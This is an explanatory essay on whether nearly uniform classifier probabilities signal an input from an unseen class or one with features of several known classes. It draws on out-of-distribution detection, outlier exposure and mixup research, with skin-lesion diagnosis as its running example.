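# Near-uniform classifier outputs: an unseen class or features of several classes?

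## What a classifier's probabilities show and the top label hides

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. After training on examples that people have labelled, it can label a new photograph of a skin lesion as melanoma or mole, or a new email as spam or not spam. Most classifiers based on neural networks compute a probability for every class on the list, then report only the most probable class.

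A classifier usually gives one class most of the probability, but sometimes the probabilities are almost equal. The input may then belong to none of the listed classes, or it may have features of several. A doctor using the classifier would want to act differently in these two cases, but the top label alone doesn't show that the probabilities were nearly equal.

### From image to label

Skin lesions will serve as a running example. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition to build classifiers for eight diagnoses, including melanoma, ordinary moles, basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis. Entrants had 25,331 labelled training images, all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that removes glare from the skin.

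To a program, such an image is a long list of pixel values, the input vector. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) sets out what a deep network usually does with it. The main body of the network turns the input vector into a list of numbers called features, which capture whatever training has made useful for telling the classes apart. A final layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

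p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one, producing the probability vector. Only the differences between logits affect this vector, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With three classes, logits of (0.03, 0, 0) give the vector (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), and logits of (4.6, 0, 0) give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

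The last step, argmax, keeps only the class with the highest probability. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that many applications need a choice. Gmail may estimate probabilities internally, but it still has to file each email under one category.

### Entropy and the effective number of classes

The standard measure of how evenly a probability vector is spread is its entropy,

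H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

The entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. With the natural logarithm, H is measured in nats, which few people can picture, so it helps to take the exponential. exp(H) is the effective number of classes, which is 1 when one class has all the probability and K when the output is uniform. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds*, a paper in computational linguistics, describes the same quantity as a generalised branching factor, which equals the number of options when all are equally likely and otherwise accounts for their unequal probabilities.

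Here are three vectors for a three-class problem, before and after 0.02 of probability moves from the first class to the second.

| Probability vector | Top label | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of classes | Vector after the change | New top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | first | 1.10 | 3.0 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | second |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | first | 0.74 | 2.1 | (0.48, 0.51, 0.01) | second |
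| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | first | 0.11 | 1.1 | (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | first |

An output is near-uniform when all K classes get a probability close to 1/K, as in (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). The output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) is not near-uniform, because the third class gets almost no probability, and its effective number of classes is lower. In both cases, a small change in the probabilities would flip the top label.

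### What the argmax decision discards

All three vectors have the same top label, so someone who sees only the label can't tell that the classifier put most of the probability on one class in one case and spread it almost evenly across the classes in another. They also can't tell that a shift of 0.02 would have changed the top label.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, trace the top label's fragility to the argmax, which is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can replace one label with another. They focus on changes to the training data, where removing a single example and retraining may barely change the probabilities but still flip the label. Making the probabilities more stable does not prevent this, because near a tie even a tiny change can be enough.

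The usual measures of classifier performance do not show it either. Accuracy is the share of inputs whose top label is correct, so each input counts as 1 or 0. If the first class is correct, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both count as 1, and after the shift of 0.02 the near-uniform one counts as 0. The statistician Frank Harrell makes the same complaint in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*: a prediction that moves from 0.0001 below a threshold to 0.0001 above it changes accuracy by 1/N, where N is the number of cases. The confusion matrix has the same limitation, because it counts how many inputs of each true class received each predicted label, and the two original vectors add one to the same cell.

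Counting top labels also distorts class totals, most of all when outputs are flat. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) considers a calibrated classifier, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, on inputs that carry no information about the class. Every input gets the same vector, the overall class frequencies, so the argmax assigns them all to the most common class. If the frequencies are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the argmax puts all of a hundred patients in the first class, although only 34 belong there, and the other two classes disappear from the count. Adding up the probabilities would give 34, 33 and 33. With a hundred outputs of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the argmax would overcount the first class by only 2.

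Harrell makes a more basic objection in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), arguing that a hard label mixes a prediction with a decision and keeps the user from weighing the costs of a wrong decision. The possible decisions may also differ from the classes. In an example from *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), a brain scan either shows a tumour or does not, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home, or take a third course if the case is too uncertain for either. The probabilities can support that choice, whereas a stored label of "tumour" doesn't show how uncertain the case is.

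### No output for "none of these" or "several of these"

Keeping the whole vector solves only part of the problem. The probabilities must sum to one even when the image belongs to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a shoe given to the skin classifier. The highest probability therefore can never fall below 1/K, which is 0.125 for the eight skin diagnoses.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, describe the hope that an unknown input would get a low probability for every class, so that a threshold could reject it. They also point out that such a network always has a most likely class, and they attribute much of the problem to the closed nature of softmax. The underlying premise, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption, is that every input belongs to one of the K predefined classes. *Latent Cognizance* (2021) makes this premise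 explicit by reading each softmax output as p(y = k | x, s), where x is the input and s is the condition that x belongs to one of the training classes. On this reading, 0.34 for melanoma means a 34% chance of melanoma if the lesion is one of the listed kinds, and the output doesn't include the probability that it is.

The same constraint also causes a problem when two classes are present together. A lesion that contains both a melanoma and a benign keratosis should score high on both, but softmax cannot give 0.9 to two classes. If it scores them equally, each gets at most 0.5, which is also the natural output for a lesion that is certainly one or the other, with even odds.

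This is a property of softmax that other output layers lack. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) uses a separate sigmoid output for each class, a number between 0 and 1 that scores whether the input belongs to that class. These outputs don't depend on each other. They can all be near 0, which means that every class is rejected, or several can be near 1, and neither pattern is possible in an ordinary softmax classifier.

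### Two readings and two responses

A known class is one that was among the training labels, and an unseen class is one that was not. The competition that Combalia and colleagues ran tested for both. Its 8,238 test images included diagnoses outside the eight, and *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 such images, about a quarter of the set. For these, every one of the eight labels is wrong. The 25 best algorithms gave a malignant diagnosis to 47.1% of them on average, which Combalia and colleagues expect would lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. (Those errors need not all have come from flat outputs, since a classifier can also be confident and wrong about an unseen class.)

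Inputs from unseen classes are one kind of out-of-distribution input, which is any input from a different distribution than the training data. Schuster (2024) gives two examples of out-of-distribution inputs in *Abstaining Machine Learning*. One is a picture of a cat given to a dog-breed classifier, which has no correct label for it. The other is a picture of a dog in the snow when all the training pictures were taken in summer. This picture is also unusual for the classifier, but the correct breed may well be among its labels.

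A mixed input has features of several known classes. It may be ambiguous, meaning that it could be any one of those classes. *When Seborrheic Keratosis Is Wearing a Mask* (Sousa, Podlipnik and colleagues, 2020) describes a 72-year-old man whose lesion showed two distinct patterns side by side. His doctors suspected a seborrheic keratosis, a common harmless growth, together with a basal cell carcinoma or a melanoma, but under the microscope they found only a seborrheic keratosis. A mixed input may instead be multi-label, meaning that it contains several classes at once. *Dermoscopic Interface Features in Melanoma–Seborrheic Keratosis Collision Tumors* (Meduri, Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-year-old woman with a collision tumour on her cheek, in which a melanoma was growing against a seborrheic keratosis. Such tumours are rare. *Collision of Basal Cell Carcinoma with Apocrine–Sebaceous–Follicular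 Unit Neoplasms* cites an incidence of 0.0017% but describes this figure as too low, perhaps because pathologists record the main tumour and ignore the second. Neither case report involved a classifier, but the diagnoses all fall under the competition's eight classes, so an image of either lesion would be a mixed input for a classifier trained on those classes.

Suppose a classifier gives each of the eight diagnoses a probability close to 0.125. If the lesion belongs to an unseen class, the user should reject all eight labels and send the case to a dermatologist. The developers should also collect and label more cases of that kind, because the list will have no right answer for them until they do. If the lesion is mixed, the list already contains at least one right answer, and possibly two. Reporting the candidate classes is then better than refusing to answer, which would discard useful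 information. For the woman with the collision tumour, the candidates needed to include melanoma. Meduri and colleagues warn that the reassuring features of the keratosis can mask a melanoma beside it.

The "inflated argmax" of Soloff and colleagues is one way to produce such a list. It returns every class that could lead by a set margin after a change to the probabilities smaller than a chosen size ε. With ε = 0.1, it returns all three classes for (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and only the first for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Shifting the probabilities by 0.02 changes neither result. A fixed top-five list always contains five classes, even when the input is easy. The inflated argmax chooses only among known classes, so if the input belongs to an unseen class, every candidate it returns is wrong.

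Research on classifiers that can decline to answer has long distinguished these situations. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection; Schuster writes of outlier and ambiguity abstention. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), novelty rejection applies where there was little or no training data, and ambiguity rejection where the label is ambiguous. However, the rejection rule in that paper compares only the highest probability with a threshold, so a user can see that the classifier declined but not which of the two situations led to it.

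Test sets often leave out either unseen classes or images with features of several classes. Combalia and colleagues included unseen diagnoses but excluded borderline melanocytic lesions, which are probably among the more ambiguous images a clinic sees. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained on 26 common skin conditions and used 199 rare ones as outliers, with separate sets of rare conditions for training and testing. For simplicity, they removed every case with more than one condition. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* instead dropped the competition's 2,047 unknown images, because its model covers only the eight known diagnoses. These choices are reasonable for each study's purpose, but they make it hard to see how one classifier treats both kinds of input.

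### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature frames the question in terms of two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, and more data does not remove it. For example, nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however many tosses they have studied. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, whether a person's or a model's. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary.

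*JUCAL* (2026) lists overlap between classes as one source of aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous lesion is an example of such overlap, while an unseen class looks more like a case of epistemic uncertainty. Schuster similarly links ambiguity, roughly, to aleatoric uncertainty and outliers to epistemic uncertainty.

The match is loose, however. Whether uncertainty "stays" depends on what we are allowed to measure. The 72-year-old's lesion was ambiguous through a dermatoscope, and more dermatoscope images of similar lesions might never have settled it, but a tissue sample did. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case of uncertainty that is not aleatoric, yet cannot be reduced by any amount of data from the setting where the model is in use. A single observation obtained by a different route removes it. Unseen classes can behave in a similar way, since a classifier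 may learn nothing about a ninth diagnosis from a million more pictures of the eight it knows. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the concepts the field needs to name, and that researchers use them in different ways.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction may not matter when a system has to answer, since it must then pick the most likely class whatever the source of the uncertainty. It starts to matter once someone can decline to answer, wait or gather more information.

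Tests of whether a measurement separates one kind of input from another usually report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If the measurement is entropy, the AUROC is the chance that a random input from the unseen classes has higher entropy than a random input from the known classes, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC applies only to the two groups being compared. The same measurement could score 0.9 at ranking unseen-class inputs above clear-cut known inputs, but only 0.5 at ranking them above mixed known inputs.

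## The case that near-uniform outputs signal an unseen class

If the hope that Bendale and Boult describe were justified, a near-uniform output from a skin classifier would warn the doctor that the diagnosis is not among the classifier's known classes. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) likewise says that inputs from outside the training distribution may get a much more uniform output over the known classes. Experiments since 2016 partly support this, and later work on how networks treat unfamiliar inputs gives a reason to expect it.

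### Flagging inputs with a low top probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, turned the expectation into a simple test. Their method flags an input as out-of-distribution if the highest probability in the vector falls below a threshold. It works on an existing classifier and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as a general baseline that is not easy to beat.

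Under this rule, a uniform vector is the most suspicious output possible, since the highest probability reaches its minimum of 1/K only when all K classes have equal probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored each output by how far it was from the uniform vector, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a vector with entropy H, this divergence equals ln K − H, so it ranks outputs in the reverse order of entropy. The results were close to those from the highest probability.

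They trained classifiers on images, text and speech and then mixed in inputs of other kinds. Some of their results for images and text:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean highest probability for the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 100 classes of small colour photographs (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
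| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Printed characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 6 Reuters news topics | 2 other Reuters topics | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 40 Reuters news topics | 12 other Reuters topics | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The three text rows give the clearest evidence about unseen classes, because the unfamiliar documents came from the same collections as the training documents and differed only in topic. In the image rows, the classifier's outputs may partly reflect a different style of picture.

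These AUROCs are mostly high, but the outputs behind them were far from uniform. With 40 topics, a uniform vector would give each topic 0.025, but the highest probability for documents on unseen topics averaged 0.47. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that uniform outputs are uncommon for out-of-distribution inputs, because the exponential in softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Their method works because the highest probability is usually lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even when both are high. An AUROC of 0.95 reflects this difference but doesn't measure what share of near-uniform outputs come from unseen classes. The highest probability also separated correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones within the known classes, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so an unseen class is not the only thing that lowers it.

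### Why unfamiliar inputs should flatten the output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a mechanism. It starts from the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. Suppose the network has to give the same vector q every time, and class k makes up a fraction π_k of the training data. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The average loss of the constant vector is then

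−(π₁ ln q₁ + … + π_K ln q_K),

which is lowest when q_k = π_k for every class. The best blind guess is therefore the vector of training class frequencies. If the classes are balanced, it is exactly uniform. Kang and colleagues call this guess the optimal constant solution, and they hypothesise that outputs drift towards it as inputs become less like the training data.

A layer takes a list of features φ from the previous layer and computes σ(Wφ + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The biases are the same for every image, so only Wφ depends on the input.

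In a trained network, the weight matrix W responds strongly to features that point in a few directions and weakly to the rest. The features of training images mostly lie along those directions, while the features of unfamiliar images overlap with them less. For example, a row of weights (1, 0) produces a response of 3 to the features (3, 0), but only 0.3 to the features (0.3, 2.98), which are about as long but point mostly in another direction. The next layer weakens this smaller signal further, so the part that depends on the input shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

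Suppose a three-class classifier has no biases in its final layer, and a familiar image produces logits of (4.6, 0, 0), which softmax turns into probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). If the features entering that layer shrink to a tenth of their length, the logits become (0.46, 0, 0) and the probabilities become (0.44, 0.28, 0.28). At a hundredth of the length, the probabilities are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). If the final layer had biases, the probabilities would instead approach the softmax of those biases as the features shrink.

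Kang and colleagues checked these steps by giving increasingly rotated or noisy images to networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, Wφ became smaller as the distortion grew, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the main directions of the weights. The output they calculated for all-zero features at a late layer closely matched the best blind guess. The same patterns appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs when the inputs were sketches and artistic renditions.

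The theory behind this covers a much simpler setting, with two classes, a particular kind of deep network, and training by infinitely small steps. There, each layer's weights in a deep and wide network respond almost only to a single direction, so a signal that leaves this direction at any layer nearly vanishes. The final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It matches the best guess made without seeing the input if those examples contain the classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, which is not guaranteed.

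As inputs move away from the training data, some networks' outputs drift to a constant, while others' become more extreme. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the drift partly to high-dimensional inputs, which leave little more than the bias when they are distant enough, and partly to normalisation layers, which keep features within bounds. It also notes that softmax outputs cannot diverge, but this doesn't explain the flattening, since (1, 0, 0) is as valid a softmax limit as the uniform vector, and some networks do become highly confident far from the training data.

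### Eight datasets and some exceptions

Kang and colleagues' main experiment used eight datasets, six labeled with classes and two with continuous values. They trained networks on one set of inputs and evaluated them on shifted inputs, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images, clip art of furniture instead of product photographs, or Amazon reviews from different users. One dataset contained dermatoscope images from patients in different countries, but the networks predicted a continuous value for those images, so the result doesn't show how a network behaves when choosing from a list of diagnoses.

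To measure how unfamiliar a shifted set was, they trained a second, simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. Its average probability for the correct answer was 0.5 when the two sets were indistinguishable and 1 when it could separate them perfectly. They also measured the average distance between the main network's outputs and the best guess possible without seeing the input, using KL divergence when the main network was a classifier. With balanced classes, this distance is ln K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the average entropy of the outputs, so a smaller distance means higher entropy. The distance fell as the sets became easier to tell apart. This held for images and text, for several loss functions, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

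The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others. Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews to make the shift larger. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that misclassified inputs tend to get a lower maximum probability anyway, so this choice alone would push the outputs in the predicted direction.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. One was a digit classifier given adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to cause errors. These images were less like the training data than ordinary test images, yet the outputs lay farther from the best blind guess, and the features were larger throughout the network. The researchers suggest that the changes had aligned the features with the weights. Another exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs had the predicted effect, but impulse noise, which scatters random specks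 over the image, made the features larger and the estimated ages higher. The researchers guess that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

Both exceptions are compatible with the mechanism, which depends on how well the features match the weights and only indirectly on how odd an image looks. But they make the hypothesis harder to apply, because nobody can tell from the image alone whether its features will match. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how strong it will be. On the shrinking of features, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that basic assumptions behind detectors based on feature length are violated, and suggests that such detectors may need special training.

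Theory about very distant inputs may also have little bearing on moderately unusual ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a detector for shifted tabular data on the similar premise that a model becomes uncertain on such data. Their theorem covers only severe shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. When they measured the underlying mechanism directly, however, they found it on nine of the ten.

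### When the best blind guess is not uniform

The best blind guess is uniform only if the classes are equally common in training. Suppose half of a skin classifier's training images were ordinary moles and the other seven diagnoses shared the rest equally. Its best blind guess would be 0.5 for moles and about 0.07 for each other diagnosis. That vector has an entropy of 1.67 nats, or 5.3 effective classes out of eight. If the classifier's output for an unseen disease moved all the way to this guess, its top prediction would be an ordinary mole, with a probability of 0.5.

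Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive the same vector in a different way in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*. They assume that the features of unseen inputs are independent of the known classes. Such an input then gives no reason to revise the class frequencies, so by Bayes' rule these frequencies are the correct output. The assumption is plausible for their example of a classifier trained on cars and given animals. It seems doubtful for skin lesions, because a ninth diagnosis will often look more like some of the eight known ones than others, and the output should then favour the ones it resembles.

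They tested the idea on classifiers trained on deliberately imbalanced selections of ImageNet. In the most imbalanced case, the baseline's highest probability was a weak detector, with an average AUROC of 0.60 over four collections of unseen images. Replacing it with the largest value of p_k − π_k, the amount by which a class's probability exceeds its training frequency, raised the AUROC only to 0.61. The same correction helped GradNorm more. GradNorm uses gradients to compare outputs with a reference vector, and changing that vector from uniform to the class frequencies raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. These results support using class frequencies, but the baseline's small gain suggests that the wrong reference vector was not its main problem.

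Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found a related pattern in a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many training images as its rarest. When detectors mistook an unfamiliar input for a known one, the classifier tended to assign it to a common class. The detectors also tended to flag known inputs from rare classes as unfamiliar. In a clinic, this second error would mean flagging cases of rare diagnoses as unfamiliar even though those diagnoses were on the classifier's list.

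Class imbalance also changes what a near-uniform output means. In the skin example, a classifier whose probabilities reflect the evidence should rate moles seven times as likely as any other diagnosis when the image is uninformative. It would output 0.125 for every class only if the image's features favoured each rarer diagnosis over a mole by a factor of seven. Such an output would therefore be evidence against the idea that the network was relying on class frequencies alone. The unseen-class interpretation is better supported when the training classes are balanced, or when the developers have corrected for their frequencies.

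### From altered images to unseen classes

Another gap between the mechanism and the claim about unseen classes is that Kang and colleagues mainly tested altered or unusual inputs that still had a known label. A sketch of a dog, for example, is still labelled as a dog, and even their datasets with new subclasses kept the original classes. Their setup explicitly keeps the relation between inputs and labels fixed and changes only the inputs. A photograph of an unseen class may have no such alteration, and could be a sharp, well-lit dermatoscope image full of the colours and textures that the network has learned to respond to.

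Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that open-set methods, which try to reject unseen classes, succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, an unseen class should be easier to detect the more its members lack the features of the known classes. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results that fit this hypothesis. For a model trained on digits, random noise and noisy digits had fewer familiar features than handwritten characters from other alphabets, and were easier to detect.

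An unseen disease that shares many features with melanoma could therefore still produce a large response and a confident output. The network may also lose some information about novelty before the logits. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights help separate the known classes from each other but discard information that could separate known from unknown classes. They detected unknown classes better by using features from both before and after this loss.

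Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network in the ordinary way on the ten handwritten digits, then gave it unknown inputs such as characters from the Devanagari script. The average length of the final features was 95 for digits and 32 for unknown inputs, so the features shrank as the mechanism requires. Mean entropy rose from 0.015 nats for digits to 0.318 for unknown inputs. The outputs for unknown inputs were therefore closer to uniform, but still far from it, since 0.318 nats corresponds to about 1.4 effective classes and a uniform output over ten digits would have 2.30 nats.

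### Training a classifier to give flat outputs

Developers can make the link much stronger by training for it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a large set of outliers to the training data, meaning inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The classifier learns the known classes as usual, but for outliers its target is the uniform vector. The loss is

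L = average over known inputs of [−ln p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K)(ln p₁(x′) + … + ln p_K(x′))],

where y is the correct class of the known input x, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets how much the outliers count. The expression for the outliers is the average of −ln p_k over all K classes, which is lowest when the output is exactly uniform. With ten classes, a uniform output has an outlier loss of 2.30. An output that gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 has a loss of 4.15, so training pushes such confident outputs towards uniform.

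Hendrycks and colleagues mostly used this loss to briefly fine-tune classifiers they had already trained. They made sure the training and test outliers did not overlap, then applied the same highest-probability test as before.

| Known classes | AUROC with ordinary training | AUROC with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of photographs) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
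| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text topics) | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The improvement extended well beyond the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at flagging emojis. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on the known classes barely changed, although the method performed poorly in later tests on larger problems. They also suggest using the class frequencies as the target when classes are imbalanced. The classifier would then learn to output those frequencies for outliers, so a near-uniform output would no longer signal an unseen class.

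Dhamija and colleagues had arrived at almost the same loss in the same year. Their entropic open-set loss uses −ln p_y for a known input and −(1/K)(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K) for an unknown one. They prove that the second expression is lowest when every class gets probability 1/K. They preferred this to adding a separate "background" class, which forces all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space, however different they are. They also prove that if the final layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero gives the uniform output. This is a simple case of the mechanism Kang and colleagues describe, except that here training drives the features of unknown inputs towards zero.

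In the digit network, the new loss raised the mean entropy for unknown inputs from 0.318 to 1.984 nats, equivalent to about 7.3 equally likely classes out of ten. It also reduced their average feature length from 32 to 1.5. Mean entropy for known digits was still only 0.050 nats, so a flat output from this network had become a good sign that the input was not a digit.

The practical gain was large for some unseen classes. Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepted only 1% of the Devanagari characters as digits. At that threshold, it accepted and correctly labelled 8% of the real digits with ordinary training and 96% with the entropic loss. In a second experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, using half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as unknown inputs. When they tested it on the other half, again accepting 1% of unknown inputs, the entropic loss raised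 the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted and correctly labelled from 23% to 35%. When the unknown test inputs were house numbers, the loss made detection slightly worse, lowering that share from 46% to 43%.

The choice of outliers seems to explain much of this variation. Dhamija and colleagues recommend unknown inputs that resemble the known classes. They found that training a digit network with letters as the unknown inputs also protected it against photographs, but training with photographs did not protect it against letters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers need not resemble the test inputs, and they put more weight on variety. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5% on their precision-recall measure with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 85.1% with thirty, and adding more barely helped. Random noise worked poorly because the network learned to recognise the noise and became no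 better at spotting other unfamiliar inputs. The two sets of advice are compatible, since Hendrycks and colleagues also found that bringing text outliers closer to the training data improved detection. For a skin classifier, a varied collection of other skin conditions would probably help more than a much larger collection of holiday photographs.

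## The case that near-uniform outputs signal features of several classes

Outlier exposure flattens the output for unfamiliar inputs because developers add flat targets to the training data. A classifier can learn to split its probability between known classes without those targets. If similar training images have different labels, the usual loss is lowest when the output matches the frequencies of those labels. An even split may then be correct for an input that resembles two known classes equally.

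### Why evenly split labels lead to evenly split outputs

Suppose a hundred training images of lesions look exactly the same, and biopsies found melanoma in 50 cases and benign keratosis in the other 50. The classifier has to give all hundred images the same output. If it gives melanoma the probability q and keratosis 1 − q, its average cross-entropy loss, or log loss, is

L(q) = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q).

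The slope of this curve is zero only at q = 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. An output of (0.9, 0.1) has an average loss of 1.20, and (0.98, 0.02) has 1.97. A confident output lowers the loss slightly on the 50 images where it is right and raises it much more on the 50 where it is wrong.

The argument works for any number of classes. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) splits the expected loss for an input into the entropy of the true label frequencies, which the classifier can't change, and the KL divergence between those frequencies and the output. The divergence is zero only when the two are equal, so the expected loss is lowest only when the output matches the frequencies. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses decision theory to reach the same result, showing that you minimize expected log loss by stating the probabilities you actually hold. The best blind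 guess that Kang and colleagues describe comes from the same calculation, with frequencies from the whole training set instead of from images that look alike.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through an example in which the input x is either −1 or 1, and the positive label occurs a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters at 1. A logistic model, which is softmax for two classes, gives the positive label the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(b + wx))). Its loss is lowest at b = 0 and w = ln 3, where the model outputs exactly 1/4 and 3/4.

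This gives the mixed-input reading an advantage, since ordinary training directly favours split outputs where classes overlap and sets no target at all for unseen classes. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) makes a similar point about the softmax layer on its own, which can learn intermediate probabilities for overlapping classes but does not become less confident far from the training data. (The shrinking of features that Kang and colleagues found happens in earlier layers.)

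But real images are never exactly alike, and a large network can memorise the label of each one. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, replaced 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained a network in the ordinary way. By the end of training, it got only 0.28% of the random labels wrong. Such a network could also learn a confident answer for each of the hundred lesions, as long as the images differ by a few pixels. The log-loss argument therefore describes the best output given the true frequencies, which a particular network may not produce.

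### Ambiguous and multi-label inputs

In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input x truly ambiguous if P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class c. Here P(c | x) is the true probability of class c given the input, so the definition doesn't depend on any classifier. A badly trained network may spread its output over several classes when shown a clear 4, but that doesn't make the digit ambiguous. The definition also covers an input with class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, for which a good classifier's output would be far from uniform.

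The log-loss argument leads us to expect an even split for an evenly ambiguous input. It also applies to a multi-label input, where several labels are true at once, but there the best output depends on how people choose the single label to record. If pathologists recorded either half of a collision tumour at random, the best output for a melanoma growing against a keratosis would be (0.5, 0.5). If they always recorded the melanoma because it is the dangerous part, the best output would be (1, 0). The same applies to ImageNet photographs that show several objects but carry one label.

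### Mixup

Some developers train for split outputs deliberately. In mixup, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, each training step takes two random examples and blends both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂  and  ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values of the two images, and each y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The share λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a cat image and a dog image blend into something like a double exposure, and the target is 0.5 for each animal. The loss is then −½ ln p_cat − ½ ln p_dog, the same expression as for the hundred identical lesions.

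Mixup became popular because it improves accuracy. For one network, it reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. It also made memorisation harder. In an experiment with random labels, a network trained with strong mixup got 86% of the random labels wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tested networks on points between two training images, the ordinary network was more likely than the mixup network to choose a class that neither image belonged to.

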